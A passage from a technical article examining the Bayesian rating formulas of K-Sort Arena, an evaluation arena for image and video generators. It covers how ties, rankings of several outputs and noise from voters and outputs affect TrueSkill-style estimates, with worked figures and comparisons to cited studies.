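A more serious loss is the correlation between the two models' capabilities. Once model 1 has beaten model 2, their capabilities are no longer independent. If later votes show that model 1 is weak, model 2 is probably weak too. In the example of two new models the correlation is 0.34, but a system with one μ and one σ per model cannot record it. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) identifies this simplification as the basis of both TrueSkill and Glicko. It saves a great deal of storage, since a full record for M models needs an M × M table, but it distorts the probabilities. By the previous section's formula, the exact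 chance that the winner of the first vote is the better model is 85%, whereas the stored means and variances imply 80%.

The simplification also makes the order of votes matter. If the loser wins a rematch, each model has one win, and an exact calculation would put both back at 25. The update instead puts the winner of the rematch at 26.5 and the other model at 23.5, because the rematch was an upset and moved the estimates further than the first vote did. Keeping the correlation would reduce this 3-point gap to about 1. The effect shrinks as σ falls, and at σ = 1 the same two results leave the models less than 0.01 apart. Vote order could still affect a new model's position while it has only a few votes.

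### Why upsets move the estimates most

When two established models are 20 points apart, the system gives the weaker one about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning a vote. If it wins, its judged score must have been higher, so its expected lead in judged score rises from −20 to +1.6. Uncertainty about the winner's capability accounts for only 2.7% of the variance in the score gap, so the winner's estimate rises by 2.7% of this 21.6-point change, or 0.59 points. That is about four and a half times its gain from winning an even contest. If the stronger model wins, the expected gap and the estimates hardly change.

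V has no upper limit. For large upsets it grows almost in proportion to the winner's deficit, because a normal curve makes extreme noise so improbable that a larger error in the ratings becomes the better explanation. By contrast, Elo's correction, S − E, cannot exceed 1, so an upset moves a rating at most twice as far as a win between equals. Weng and Lin's version of the Bayesian update for the logistic curve has the same limit for given values of σ and β.

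This makes the normal rule more sensitive to mistaken votes. A misclick in favour of a very weak model looks the same as an extraordinary upset, so it produces the same large step. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) suggests replacing the normal curve with another performance model to limit the influence of outlying results. K-Sort Arena keeps the normal curve, and its formulas do not give implausible votes less weight.

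### Why σ does not reveal contradictory votes

Cutting one side off a bell curve narrows it but never reduces its width to zero. W is the fraction of the variance that the cut removes, so it lies between 0 and 1. The share σ₁²/c² is also below 1, so every vote with a winner reduces the variance of each model's capability, but never to zero. The reduction is largest after an upset. Between established models, W is 0.006 when a 20-point favourite wins, 0.64 in an even contest and 0.94 when the 20-point underdog wins.

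Two conflicting votes can reduce σ more than two that agree. After the first vote between two new models, both have σ = 7.19. If the same model wins the rematch, σ falls to 6.56, but if the other model wins, σ falls to 6.08. The formula's assumptions justify this seemingly odd result. Two wins by the same model show that it is probably ahead but give little information about the size of the gap, whereas one win each suggests that the models are close together, which limits the gap in both directions.

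The argument assumes that β is right and that one capability scale is enough to predict the votes. Suppose an established model with an estimate of 25 beats a model at 45 and then loses to a model at 5. Each result had about a 1 in 2,000 chance. A person reading this record would suspect careless voters, unusual prompts or a model that is good at one kind of task and bad at another. But the update just moves the estimate up by 0.59, then down by about the same amount, and reduces the variance roughly one and a half times as fast as two even contests would.

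*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives the same update for comparing AI models, recommends using σ to identify models that need more evaluation data. This works when a model has too few votes, but σ will miss a model with many votes that contradict each other, because it measures how much information the votes would contain if the assumptions held. The variance that TrueSkill adds between games would not fix this, because the amount does not depend on the results.

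Glicko-2, the successor to Glicko, has a partial remedy. It adds a third number for each player, volatility, which rises when results are more erratic than expected from the rating and its deviation. Higher volatility then increases the rating deviation. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) describes volatility as governing how rapidly skill can change. Changing skill is the wrong explanation for conflicting votes about a model with fixed weights, but the wider uncertainty would still be a useful warning.

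An arena could also track Φ(x), the probability it gave each result beforehand, which every update already calculates. Microsoft Research says in its guide to TrueSkill that the system can track how plausible game outcomes are, but warns against treating implausible ones as proof of cheating. In an arena, if improbable results occurred far more often than the forecasts predict, that would show that β is too small or the rule is wrong, even if σ were low.

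### What happens to ties

Both of K-Sort Arena's voting modes let a visitor declare a tie, a result that V and W do not cover. TrueSkill handles ties with a draw margin, ε. A player wins only if the judged score is higher by more than ε, and any smaller difference is a draw. Herbrich and colleagues set the margin from the share of games that end in draws. For two equally skilled players,

$$P(\text{draw}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right) - 1$$

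If 10% of such games are draws, the margin ε is 0.74 on the default scale. Winn's *Extensions to the core model* treats the margin as another unknown and estimates it from the results.

The draw margin makes a win slightly more informative, because the winner had to outperform the loser by more than that margin. In an example from the documentation for trueskill, a Python version of the system, the winner's estimated skill rises to 29.396 after a first game and σ falls to 7.171, compared with 29.205 and 7.195 when draws are impossible. A 10% draw rate reproduces the example exactly.

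Draws need their own versions of V and W, which Weng and Lin write out. A draw moves unequal estimates closer together. If two established models are 20 points apart, a draw lowers the stronger one's estimate by about 0.54 points, nearly as much as a loss would. Between two new models with the same estimate, a draw leaves both estimates at 25 but reduces σ to 6.46. This is a larger reduction than a win produces, because a draw limits the difference between the judged scores to a narrow range.

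K-Sort Arena's printed formulas have no such functions. They add up terms for the opponents that a model beat and the opponents that beat it, but have no term for an opponent with the same rank. Weng and Lin's general formulas handle that case separately. Under K-Sort Arena's printed formulas, a tie between two models therefore changes neither model's μ nor its σ. Two new models that only faced each other and always tied would stay at σ = 8.33.

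Ignoring ties may do little harm. Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, about 160,000 in all, in which 30 to 40% of votes were ties. They ran each system with and without updates for ties, and scored both versions on predicting ties as well as wins. Skipping updates for ties improved accuracy on average for every system, by a relative 3.0% for Elo but only 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of votes at random did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from making fewer updates.

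Tang and colleagues think a tie often reflects the prompt more than the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 votes and found that ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings hardly mattered, since ties were only 4 to 11% less likely even in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

A draw margin predicts a stronger effect. If equal models tie 35% of the time, a pair in which the favourite wins 82% of decisive votes should tie 28% of the time, about a fifth less often. But these votes compared answers written by language models, and two models can give the same correct answer to a simple question. Image prompts rarely have a single correct answer, so ties between image generators may have other causes, and K-Sort Arena's formulas could be discarding more useful evidence than these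 results suggest.

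## How a ranking of several outputs changes the estimates

K-Sort Arena normally shows four outputs at once, so a full ranking settles six pairs in one round. Li and colleagues apply the pairwise update to each model and each of its opponents, then add up the corrections:

$$\hat\mu_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i^2\left(\sum_{q \text{ beaten by } i} \frac{1}{c_{iq}}\,V\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_q}{c_{iq}}\right) - \sum_{q \text{ that beat } i} \frac{1}{c_{iq}}\,V\!\left(\frac{\mu_q-\mu_i}{c_{iq}}\right)\right)$$

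$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \sum_{q \text{ beaten by } i} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c_{iq}^2}\,W\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_q}{c_{iq}}\right) - \sum_{q \text{ that beat } i} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c_{iq}^2}\,W\!\left(\frac{\mu_q-\mu_i}{c_{iq}}\right)\right)$$

V and W are the functions from the pairwise update, and c now has a separate value for each pair. A model that finishes second of four gets two upward corrections and one downward correction. Each comparison reduces the model's variance, whether the model won or lost. All the corrections use the estimates from before the round.

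Li and colleagues present the sum as a generalisation of the two-model case but do not derive it separately. Weng and Lin had already published and explained the same sum for games with many players. With normal noise, the exact probability of a ranking of k players is an integral in k − 1 dimensions. Weng and Lin replace it with a product of probabilities, one for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each pair contributes its own correction.

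The product would be exact if the pairs were independent contests, but they share outputs. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs from one prompt and one voter, whereas six separate votes would involve twelve outputs and up to six prompts and six voters. If the winner's image happened to come out unusually well, that luck helped it in all three of its pairs. When four models are equally good, each wins all three of its pairs in a quarter of the rankings, but it would win three independent contests only an eighth of the time.

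### Four new models in one round

Suppose four new models, all on TrueSkill's defaults (μ = 25, σ = 8.33, β = 4.17), appear in one round and a voter ranks them. Each pair has c = 13.2, and V(0) = 0.80, so a single win raises a model's μ by 4.2. The top model gets this increase three times, for a total of 12.6. Each pair also removes 25.5% of the starting variance, so three pairs remove 76.4% and reduce σ to 8.33 × √0.236, or 4.05.

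In this symmetrical case we can also work out the exact answer.

1. Before the vote, each judged score has a variance of 69.4 + 17.4 = 86.8 and so a standard deviation of 9.32. The four scores are independent.
2. The ranking reveals that the top model's score is the largest of the four. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution has a mean of 1.029 and a variance of 0.492. The winner's judged score is therefore expected to be 1.029 × 9.32 = 9.6 points above 25, with a variance of 0.492 × 86.8 = 42.7.
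3. Uncertainty about capability makes up 80% of the variance of a judged score, so 80% of the 9.6 points passes to the estimate. The winner rises by 7.7 points.
4. Even if the judged score were known exactly, 20% of the original variance in capability would remain, which is 13.9. Not knowing the score adds 0.8² × 42.7 = 27.3. The total is 41.2, so σ is 6.4.

The same steps work for the other places. For comparison, the table includes Weng and Lin's alternative, which needs less computation because it uses only neighbouring pairs: first against second, second against third, and third against fourth.

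| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | σ of 1st and 4th | σ of 2nd and 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs added up | +12.6 | +4.2 | −4.2 | −12.6 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Neighbouring pairs added up | +4.2 | 0 | 0 | −4.2 | 7.19 | 5.84 |
| Exact | +7.7 | +2.2 | −2.2 | −7.7 | 6.42 | 5.82 |

K-Sort Arena's sum moves the winner's estimate 64% too far and makes the result look much more certain than it is. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking moves the winner's estimate too little, and it leaves the estimates for the two middle models unchanged because each has one win and one loss.

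Shared outputs cause only a small part of the overshoot in this example. If the winner had beaten three other new models in three separate votes, with a fresh output each time, the exact gain would be 8.4 points and σ would fall to 6.2. So about 4.2 of the 4.9 excess points come from adding three corrections computed from the same starting estimates. In separate votes, each win makes the next one less surprising, so the corrections shrink.

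For established models, by contrast, nearly all of the excess comes from counting one good output three times. With σ = 1, three separate wins over equal opponents add about 0.39 points, the same as the sum gives, but a first place in a ranking of four should add 0.24.

The sum makes each step 64% too large for a given σ, but over many rounds it also shrinks σ² to about 60% of its proper value, so the two errors nearly cancel. For evenly matched models, the estimates end up almost as accurate as those from an exact calculation. However, the true error is about 29% larger than the reported σ indicates, so any leaderboard score that subtracts a multiple of σ subtracts too little.

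### When the variance turns negative

In a series of separate votes, each vote removes a fraction of the variance that is left. The sum takes every fraction from the starting amount, so it can remove more than there is. With six new models of equal estimates, each model has five opponents, and the variance factor is

$$1 - 5 \times 0.40 \times 0.637 = -0.27$$

A variance can't be negative, and the next update would need its square root. Five successive cuts of 25.5%, each applied to the remaining variance, would have left 23% of the original.

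The same can happen in ordinary use with K = 4. When a new model meets three established models whose estimates equal its own, uncertainty about the new model makes up two-thirds of c² instead of 40%, so three opponents give the same factor of −0.27. If the new model wins, the sum raises its estimate by 16.3 points, compared with 7.4 in an exact calculation that treats the opponents' capabilities as known.

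*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints the formulas for a follow-up system in which an AI judge replaces the human voters. Each round compares one new model with four established ones. On TrueSkill's scale, the factor for four established equals would be −0.70.

Weng and Lin use two safeguards that neither paper mentions. They set a floor of 0.0001 on the variance factor. They also multiply each variance reduction by either σ/c or one divided by the number of players, which slows the fall of σ but does not affect the change in μ. In the example of four new models, the σ/c version gives σ = 6.0, close to the exact values. It is not quite enough for a new model against three established equals, where the variance factor would still be −0.04 without the floor.

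A floor prevents the program from failing but can make the ratings worse. If six new models hit Weng and Lin's floor in their first round, the winner's rating rises 21 points and its σ drops from 8.33 to 0.083. Later votes can then hardly move the rating, so one lucky image would fix the model's place for thousands of rounds.

Something similar may explain a failure in Weng and Lin's own tests. They ran each method on the *Halo 2* games that Herbrich and colleagues had used to test TrueSkill, and counted how often it wrongly predicted which of two players would finish higher. The free-for-all set has 5,943 games with up to eight players each.

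| Update | Error, free-for-all | Error, one against one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, all pairs, σ/c scaling | 44.7% | 32.4% |
| Normal curve, all pairs, scaling by number of players | 33.1% | 32.7% |
| Logistic curve, all pairs | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Logistic curve, neighbouring pairs | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| Plackett-Luce | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| TrueSkill | 30.8% | 32.4% |

The first row is K-Sort Arena's rule with both safeguards added. It does as well as the others with two players, but with eight it is not much better than guessing. Weng and Lin suspect that σ quickly fell to zero while μ became hugely positive or negative, and the arithmetic supports this. With eight new players, the variance factor is −0.13 even after scaling, so the floor applies, and the winner gains 29 points in one game. Slowing the fall of σ further, as in the second row, removed most of the problem. Weng and Lin still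 advise against the normal-curve version and recommend the logistic or Plackett-Luce version.

The logistic version sums over the same dependent pairs, so dependence alone cannot explain why the normal version failed. With Weng and Lin's settings, the logistic curve implies noisier results and produces smaller corrections. It would move the estimate for the winner among four new models by 7.9 points, close to the exact figure for normal noise.

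Different settings would also keep K-Sort Arena's variance positive. With K = 4, a new model facing three established models of equal estimated skill needs a β of at least 0.67 times its starting σ, compared with TrueSkill's 0.5. Li and colleagues publish neither β nor the starting σ, but they have released the platform's code. Anyone reproducing the leaderboard can check for a floor or a scaling factor in update_skill.py and update_skill_video.py, which contain the updates for image and video models.

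Judging by its published leaderboard, the platform does not seem to apply the printed formulas with TrueSkill's settings. *K-Sort Eval* reports that by September 2025 the image leaderboard was based on more than 1,800 votes, or about 200 rounds per model. With TrueSkill's β, the printed rule should have reduced σ to about 0.3 in evenly matched rounds, but the leaderboard shows values between 0.65 and 0.78. A β of about 9 would explain these values. The small variance that TrueSkill adds between games, which the printed formulas omit, would nearly explain them, since it would keep σ at about 0.60 in evenly matched four-way rounds.

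### How many pairwise votes a ranking is worth

Li and colleagues state that one ranking of K outputs is theoretically equivalent to K(K − 1)/2 pairwise votes. On that basis, they converted their first 1,000 votes into 6,000 comparisons, and *K-Sort Eval* converts 1,800 image votes into 10,800. Li and colleagues assume that each pair brings some benefit and that "this benefit is additive". But the six pairwise results in a ranking of four outputs partly repeat one another, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Such a ranking has only 24 possible outcomes, compared with 64 for six separate votes.

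To put a number on the repetition, we can compare how precisely rankings and pairwise votes measure the gaps between models. Take models of about equal capability, with independent normal noise of the same size in every judged score. Let m be the average of the first, second, and each later draw when K standard normal draws are sorted by size. The value of a ranking in separate pairwise votes is then

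$$\frac{\pi}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K} m_r^2$$

For K = 4 the averages are 1.029, 0.297, −0.297 and −1.029. Their squares add up to 2.30, and multiplying by π/2 gives 3.6. A similar calculation covers rounds in which the voter picks only the best output.

| K | Pairs in a full ranking | Value in pairwise votes | Pairs in a best-only vote | Value in pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
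| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.0 |

A ranking of four outputs therefore provides much more information than one pairwise vote, but less than six separate votes. If all 1,800 image votes were full rankings of evenly matched models, they would provide about as much information as 6,500 pairwise votes. Counting each pair as a separate vote overstates the information more as K, the number of outputs ranked, increases, because the number of pairs grows with the square of K while the information grows only slightly faster than K.

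Even 3.6 may be too high, because it assumes that the noise in the four judged scores is independent. A voter who dislikes glossy images will mark down every glossy one in the round, and a voter who reads the scale backwards will reverse all six pairs. Six separate voters, each judging one pair, would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits each ranking into pairs that share no items, which makes the pairs in its statistical tests independent under its assumptions. A ranking of four then yields only two pairs. This is safe for a test that relies on independence, but it discards nearly half of the information.

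### Treating the ranking as a whole

TrueSkill keeps the shared scores in the calculation. Each player has one performance per game, and the ranking requires first place to exceed second, second to exceed third, and so on. Together, these conditions imply the order of every other pair. A performance in the middle of the ranking appears in two conditions, so information from one affects the other. TrueSkill passes estimates back and forth along the chain, replacing each with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, until they stop changing. Weng and Lin's neighbouring-pairs shortcut instead treats the neighbouring results as separate games and does not move the middle players up or down.

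Weng and Lin found that TrueSkill took 13 seconds on the free-for-all data, while their logistic sum took 1.2 seconds. Their program was also shorter, at fewer than 100 lines compared with more than 500 for TrueSkill. Speed matters for a gaming service with millions of players, but an arena with a few thousand votes could easily use the slower method.

The Plackett-Luce model avoids the difficult integral by changing the shape of the noise. It extends the Bradley-Terry rule to rankings by treating a ranking as a chain of choices. The voter picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of those that remain, until one is left. At each stage, an output's chance of being picked is its share of the remaining worth:

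$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{l=i}^{K} e^{\theta_l}}$$

If four models have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the chance that a voter ranks them in that order is 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 13%. If their worths are equal, the chance is 1/24, or about 4%.

*A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports* (Glickman and Hennessy, 2015) used this rule to rate 268 women from the results of downhill ski races between 2002 and 2013. Its fast version keeps a mean and a variance for each skier, as K-Sort Arena does for each model. After a set of races, it finds the abilities that best fit both the earlier estimates and the complete rankings, then calculates the new variances from how sharply the fit worsens around those abilities. It discards the correlations between skiers, as TrueSkill does. But its variances cannot turn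 negative, because it treats each finishing order as one result and adds that information to the earlier estimates.

Their treatment of ties would also fill a gap in K-Sort Arena's printed formulas, which ignore ties. When three skiers tie for second place, the full version of the method averages over their six possible orders. The tie still affects the skiers' standing relative to everyone else, but it doesn't rank them against one another.

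Plackett-Luce corresponds to judged scores with Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution in which unusually high scores are more common than unusually low ones. A first place is therefore easier to explain as luck than a last place. In Weng and Lin's version, a ranking of four new models changes their estimates by +2.8, +1.6, −0.3 and −4.0 points, from first to last, so the last-placed model loses more than the first-placed model gains. Image generators may have the opposite skew. If a good model occasionally produces a distorted hand or garbled text, its unusual results will mostly be bad.

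A simpler repair keeps the pairs but weights them. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) describes schemes that weight each pair according to the two positions it joins. They can weight all pairs equally or use only the pairs between one position and those below it. For K-Sort Arena, multiplying every correction by 0.6, the ratio of 3.6 to 6, would remove most of the error. In the example of four new models, this would move the winner by 7.6 points and reduce σ to 6.1, compared with the exact values of 7.7 and 6.4. With three established opponents, the variance would stay positive, but the winner would still gain 9.8 points instead of 7.4.

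### Ranking all four or picking the best

K-Sort Arena lets voters rank all the outputs, which gives the most pairs per vote, or pick only the best, which gives the fewest. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) shows that a vote ranking the top m of k outputs contains m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs. With four outputs, a vote contains three pairs if the voter picks only the best, five if they rank the top two and six if they rank all four.

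Li and colleagues use these counts to compare effort. They say a best-only vote takes one click, like a pairwise vote, and is K − 1 times as efficient as one, while a full ranking takes K clicks and is (K − 1)/2 times as efficient. With K = 4, that would be 3 and 1.5 pairwise votes per click, but the values in the table above give only 2.2 and 0.9. Measured by clicks alone, ranking four outputs is therefore slightly less efficient than voting on pairs. But clicks are a small part of the work, because the voter also has to read the prompt and look at the images, and the platform has to generate them. A full ranking of four outputs is worth 3.6 pairwise votes, which would require about seven outputs.

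When all four models start level, a full ranking adds no information about the winner beyond what a best-only vote provides. The winner's exact gain is 7.7 points either way, because the order of the other three does not change how far ahead it is likely to be. A full ranking does improve the estimates for the other three. After a best-only vote, each of them falls by 2.6 points and has a σ of 7.3. A full ranking separates them by up to 10 points and lowers σ to between 5.8 and 6.4.

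The value of a best-only vote depends heavily on the shape of the noise. Under Plackett-Luce, which assumes Gumbel noise, a best-only vote among equal models carries as much information as 2(1 − 1/K) pairwise votes, where K is the number of outputs. This is 1.5 for four outputs and stays below 2 however many the voter sees. A full ranking of four outputs is equivalent to 3.8 pairwise votes, close to the 3.6 under normal noise. Because first place depends so much on luck under Gumbel noise, the most informative result is which output came last, and a best-only vote doesn't record it.

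Splitting a best-only vote into pairs can also bias the estimates. The vote shows which of A and B is better only if one of them wins the whole round, which happens when that model produces an especially good output. If noise is normally distributed, a small advantage has a larger effect on which model wins in such rounds. Suppose A would win 63% of head-to-head votes against B. In best-of-four rounds with two other similar models, A would win about 66% of the rounds that either A or B wins. A program that treats these as ordinary pairwise results will overestimate the gap between A and B by about 22%, and more votes will not correct the error.

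A complete ranking avoids this bias because it records the order of A and B in every round they share. Under Plackett-Luce, best-only votes avoid it too, since the ratio between two models' chances of being picked is the same whatever else is on screen. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses this rule for best-only votes, where each item's chance of being picked is its worth divided by the total worth of the items shown. Other incomplete rankings can still cause errors. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) considers rankings that leave the order of some items open, and warns that extracting every available pair and weighting them equally leaves an error "even with infinite samples". An arena that mixes full rankings, best-only votes and ties should therefore record the type of each vote, not just a list of pairs.

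### Whether more outputs make voters less reliable

All of these values assume that β is the same whether a voter compares two outputs or ranks four. β may be higher for rankings, because a voter with four outputs has more to keep in mind and may choose a favourite carefully but place the rest in a hurry. The number of votes needed grows with the square of β, so if ranking four outputs raised β by half, a ranking would be worth 1.6 pairwise votes instead of 3.6. If β rose by a factor of 1.9, it would be worth no more than one.

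To measure effort, Li and colleagues timed ten trained participants as they voted on sets of two, four and six images, with short prompts of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and long ones of about 120. They separated the time spent reading the prompt from the time spent on the images. They concluded that the extra effort of voting on four images instead of two stays "within an acceptable range". With long prompts, reading took up more of the total time, so the number of images mattered less.

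That pattern makes sense because a voter reads the prompt only once, however many images follow. Suppose reading the prompt takes 10 seconds and comparing two images takes 5, for a total of 15 seconds. Ranking four images is then worthwhile if the whole round takes less than 3.6 times as long, or 54 seconds. If the prompt takes 30 seconds to read, the limit rises to 126 seconds.

But the study measured only how long people took, so participants who rushed the lower places without judging them well would have looked efficient. All ten had also been trained for the task, so their times may not apply to casual visitors. Li and colleagues chose K = 4 partly because K = 6 brought little further gain in their simulations, which also do not show how well human voters handle six images.

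Researchers could test this directly by having the same people judge the same images in pairs on one day and in sets of four on another, then comparing how often each person's choices agree. If agreement on a given pair is equally high in both formats, β does not depend on K. If it is lower in sets of four, the arena needs a larger β for its rankings than for its pairwise votes.

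## What the noise term contains and how its size can be measured

Repeated votes could show whether ranking four outputs makes voters noisier than comparing two, but no votes, repeated or not, fix the size of β itself. Multiplying every score and every standard deviation by the same positive number k leaves the predictions unchanged:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\theta_A - k\theta_B}{\sqrt{2}\,k\beta}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_A - \theta_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

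The factor k also cancels out of the probability that A is the better model, because each vote moves the estimates k times as far on a scale that is k times as wide.

A β that all models and voters share is therefore a unit of measurement. TrueSkill sets it at 4.17 points. On the chess scale, β is about 196 points for a normal curve with the same slope as the logistic curve at equal ratings. One TrueSkill point then equals about 47 chess points, so the larger β does not mean that chess results are noisier.

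Only ratios to β are meaningful, such as the gap between two models divided by β. The starting σ divided by β represents how far apart the organisers expect models to be. This assumption matters less as votes accumulate.

K-Sort Arena's documentation does not specify the unit of its scores, because Li and colleagues publish neither a value for β nor an account of how they chose one. They do publish typical values for two other constants. The first, η = 3.0, is the multiple of σ that the leaderboard subtracts from each estimate, and it means the same on any scale. The second, α = 1.0, controls how strongly the system favours pairings it has seldom tried. The matchmaking formula adds the term containing α to a difference between two scores, so a value of 1.0 has a different effect on a scale where β is 4.17 than on one where β is 1.

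The formulas allow a separate β for each model, and votes could in principle reveal the ratios between these values. Suppose four models are equally capable but one has twice the β of the others. In pairwise votes, every model wins half the time. In rankings of four, the model with the larger β comes first 35% of the time and last 35% of the time, while each of the others comes first about 22% of the time and last about as often. Full rankings could therefore identify erratic models, but K-Sort Arena's update changes only μ and σ and takes every β as given.

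### Three sources of noise

A judged score can differ from capability for three reasons. The first is output variation. An image generator may produce a convincing portrait for one prompt and a hand with six fingers for the next, and any voter would notice the difference. The second is lasting taste, which is the difference between one voter's settled opinion of an output and the average voter's. Someone who dislikes saturated colours will mark down the same picture today and next month. The third is momentary error, which covers whatever would change if the same person judged the same outputs again, such as a misclick, a missed detail or an arbitrary choice between near-equal outputs.

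If the three are independent, their variances add:

$$\beta^2 = \beta_{\text{output}}^2 + \beta_{\text{taste}}^2 + \beta_{\text{moment}}^2$$

On most arenas, only the visitor who entered the prompt judges the outputs. Each vote therefore contains a new draw of all three kinds of noise, and only their sum affects the result. An arena would produce the same kind of record whether the noise came from variation in the models' outputs or from inconsistent voters.

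The difference matters when organisers try to reduce the noise. Li and colleagues attribute β to the voters and aim their precautions at them. Professors and graduate students in visual generation cast the first thousand or so votes, after training and with written guidelines that gave equal weight to how well an image matched the prompt and how good it looked. Such measures can reduce differences in taste and careless mistakes, but they can't reduce the variation in a model's outputs. If that variation accounts for half of β², eliminating all differences and mistakes among voters would lower β by only 29%.

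### Designs that tell the sources apart

Researchers can separate the sources by holding some things constant between two votes and changing others. Take two equally capable models, A and B, and let D be the judged score of A's output minus that of B's. A voter picks A when D is positive. If two voters see the same outputs, their values of D share the part that comes from output variation but not the part that comes from taste or momentary error. The correlation between the two values is then ρ, output variation's share of β². Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

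$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6 and the voters agree only 67% of the time, even though half of the variance comes from outputs that both of them saw.

If one voter judges the same pair of outputs twice, the two votes also share that voter's lasting taste, so any remaining disagreement is momentary error. Generating several outputs for each prompt makes it possible to separate output variation due to the prompt, such as a model's weakness at drawing crowds, from variation due to luck in sampling. The table assumes that prompts account for 30% of β², sampling for 20%, taste for 30% and momentary error for 20%.

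| The two votes have in common | Shared variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two models | 0% | 50% |
| The prompt, with fresh outputs and another voter | 30% | 60% |
| The outputs, with another voter | 50% | 67% |
| The outputs and the voter | 80% | 80% |

An agreement rate of a corresponds to a shared variance of sin(π(a − ½)). Subtracting one row's shared variance from the next row's gives each component's share of β².

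The formula needs a correction when one model is more capable, because voters agree partly by favouring that model. If A wins 75% of all votes, two votes on unrelated outputs will go to the same model 62.5% of the time. Without the correction, the formula counts the effect of the capability difference as output variation.

People who vote on the same pair twice may remember their first answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reduced that risk by leaving a substantial delay and reversing the order of the two responses. Its annotators rated how similar the responses were on a five-point scale, rather than choosing the better one. They gave exactly the same overall rating both times in 16 of 24 cases.

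Even when many people vote on each pair, repeat judgements by the same annotator are still needed. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each judged the same 400 pairs of answers. This design can show that an annotator regularly prefers short answers. But an annotator's unusual choice on a single pair could reflect a particular taste or a slip, and only a second judgement of that pair by the same annotator could tell which.

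### Why arenas mostly collect one vote per prompt

The designs that measure voter noise are usually worse at ranking models. Suppose an arena can afford 100 votes on two closely matched models, each from a different person. If every vote has its own prompt, the winner's share has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Alternatively, the arena could use 25 prompts and show each pair of outputs to four voters. With ρ = 0.5, votes on the same outputs agree 67% of the time. The correlation between two such votes is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.33, and each vote has three others on the same outputs, so the variance grows by a factor of

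$$1 + 3 \times 0.33 = 2$$

The standard error rises to 7.1 points, so the 100 votes give only as much precision as 50 independent ones. Averaging the four voters' choices reduces their individual noise, but if A's image happened to come out badly, all four saw the same bad image, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

Studies of other kinds of human evaluation support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating translated documents once each gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), using more items with fewer ratings each worked better when the measure was how many items each model won, but worse when it was how far a model's answers lay from the human ones.

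*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) argues for more annotators per item. The team resampled ratings from three datasets on safety, toxicity and offensiveness to find the smallest number of annotations that could separate two simulated models. The best designs used 40 to 100 ratings per conversation on a set of 350 conversations rated by 123 people, but a single rating per comment was enough for about half of the measures on a set of social media comments. The simulated models were scored by how closely they reproduced human answers, and some measures compared the whole spread of those answers. The spread matters less to an arena that ranks models by average preference. Pandita and colleagues also warn that treating every rating as independent overstates significance when the same people rate many items, which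 matters for an arena's intervals too.

New prompts can lose their advantage when outputs are expensive. In the example above, 25 prompts with four votes each are as precise as 50 prompts with one. The first design needs 50 more votes, and the second needs 25 more sets of outputs. If a set of outputs costs more than two votes, as may happen with long videos, showing each set to four people is cheaper.

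An arena could get a good ranking and also measure voter noise by collecting single votes on most prompts and showing a sample of the output pairs to a second voter. The sample has to be fairly large. With 250 doubly judged pairs and an agreement rate of 67%, the 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.33 to 0.65. This rules out a β made up almost entirely of voter noise or almost entirely of output variation, but it doesn't show which is larger.

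### How often voters agree, with others and with themselves

The recent measurement closest to K-Sort Arena's task is in *WORLDJEN*, a benchmark for video generators (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026). Seven annotators compared videos from six models on 50 prompts, with the models' names hidden and no option to declare a tie. The annotators agreed 66.9% of the time on average. One of them judged all 750 pairs twice and picked the same video both times for 89.7% of them.

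The six models differed in quality, and Inbasekar and colleagues' estimated ratings imply that two votes on unrelated videos would favour the same model about 56% of the time. After adjusting for this, the arcsine formula gives output variation as roughly 40% of β², lasting taste as a little over half and momentary error as 6%. The momentary error figure is the least reliable because it comes from a single annotator, who was also a co-author and may have remembered some of the pairs. The team generated only one video per model and prompt, so we can't tell how much of the output variation came from random sampling.

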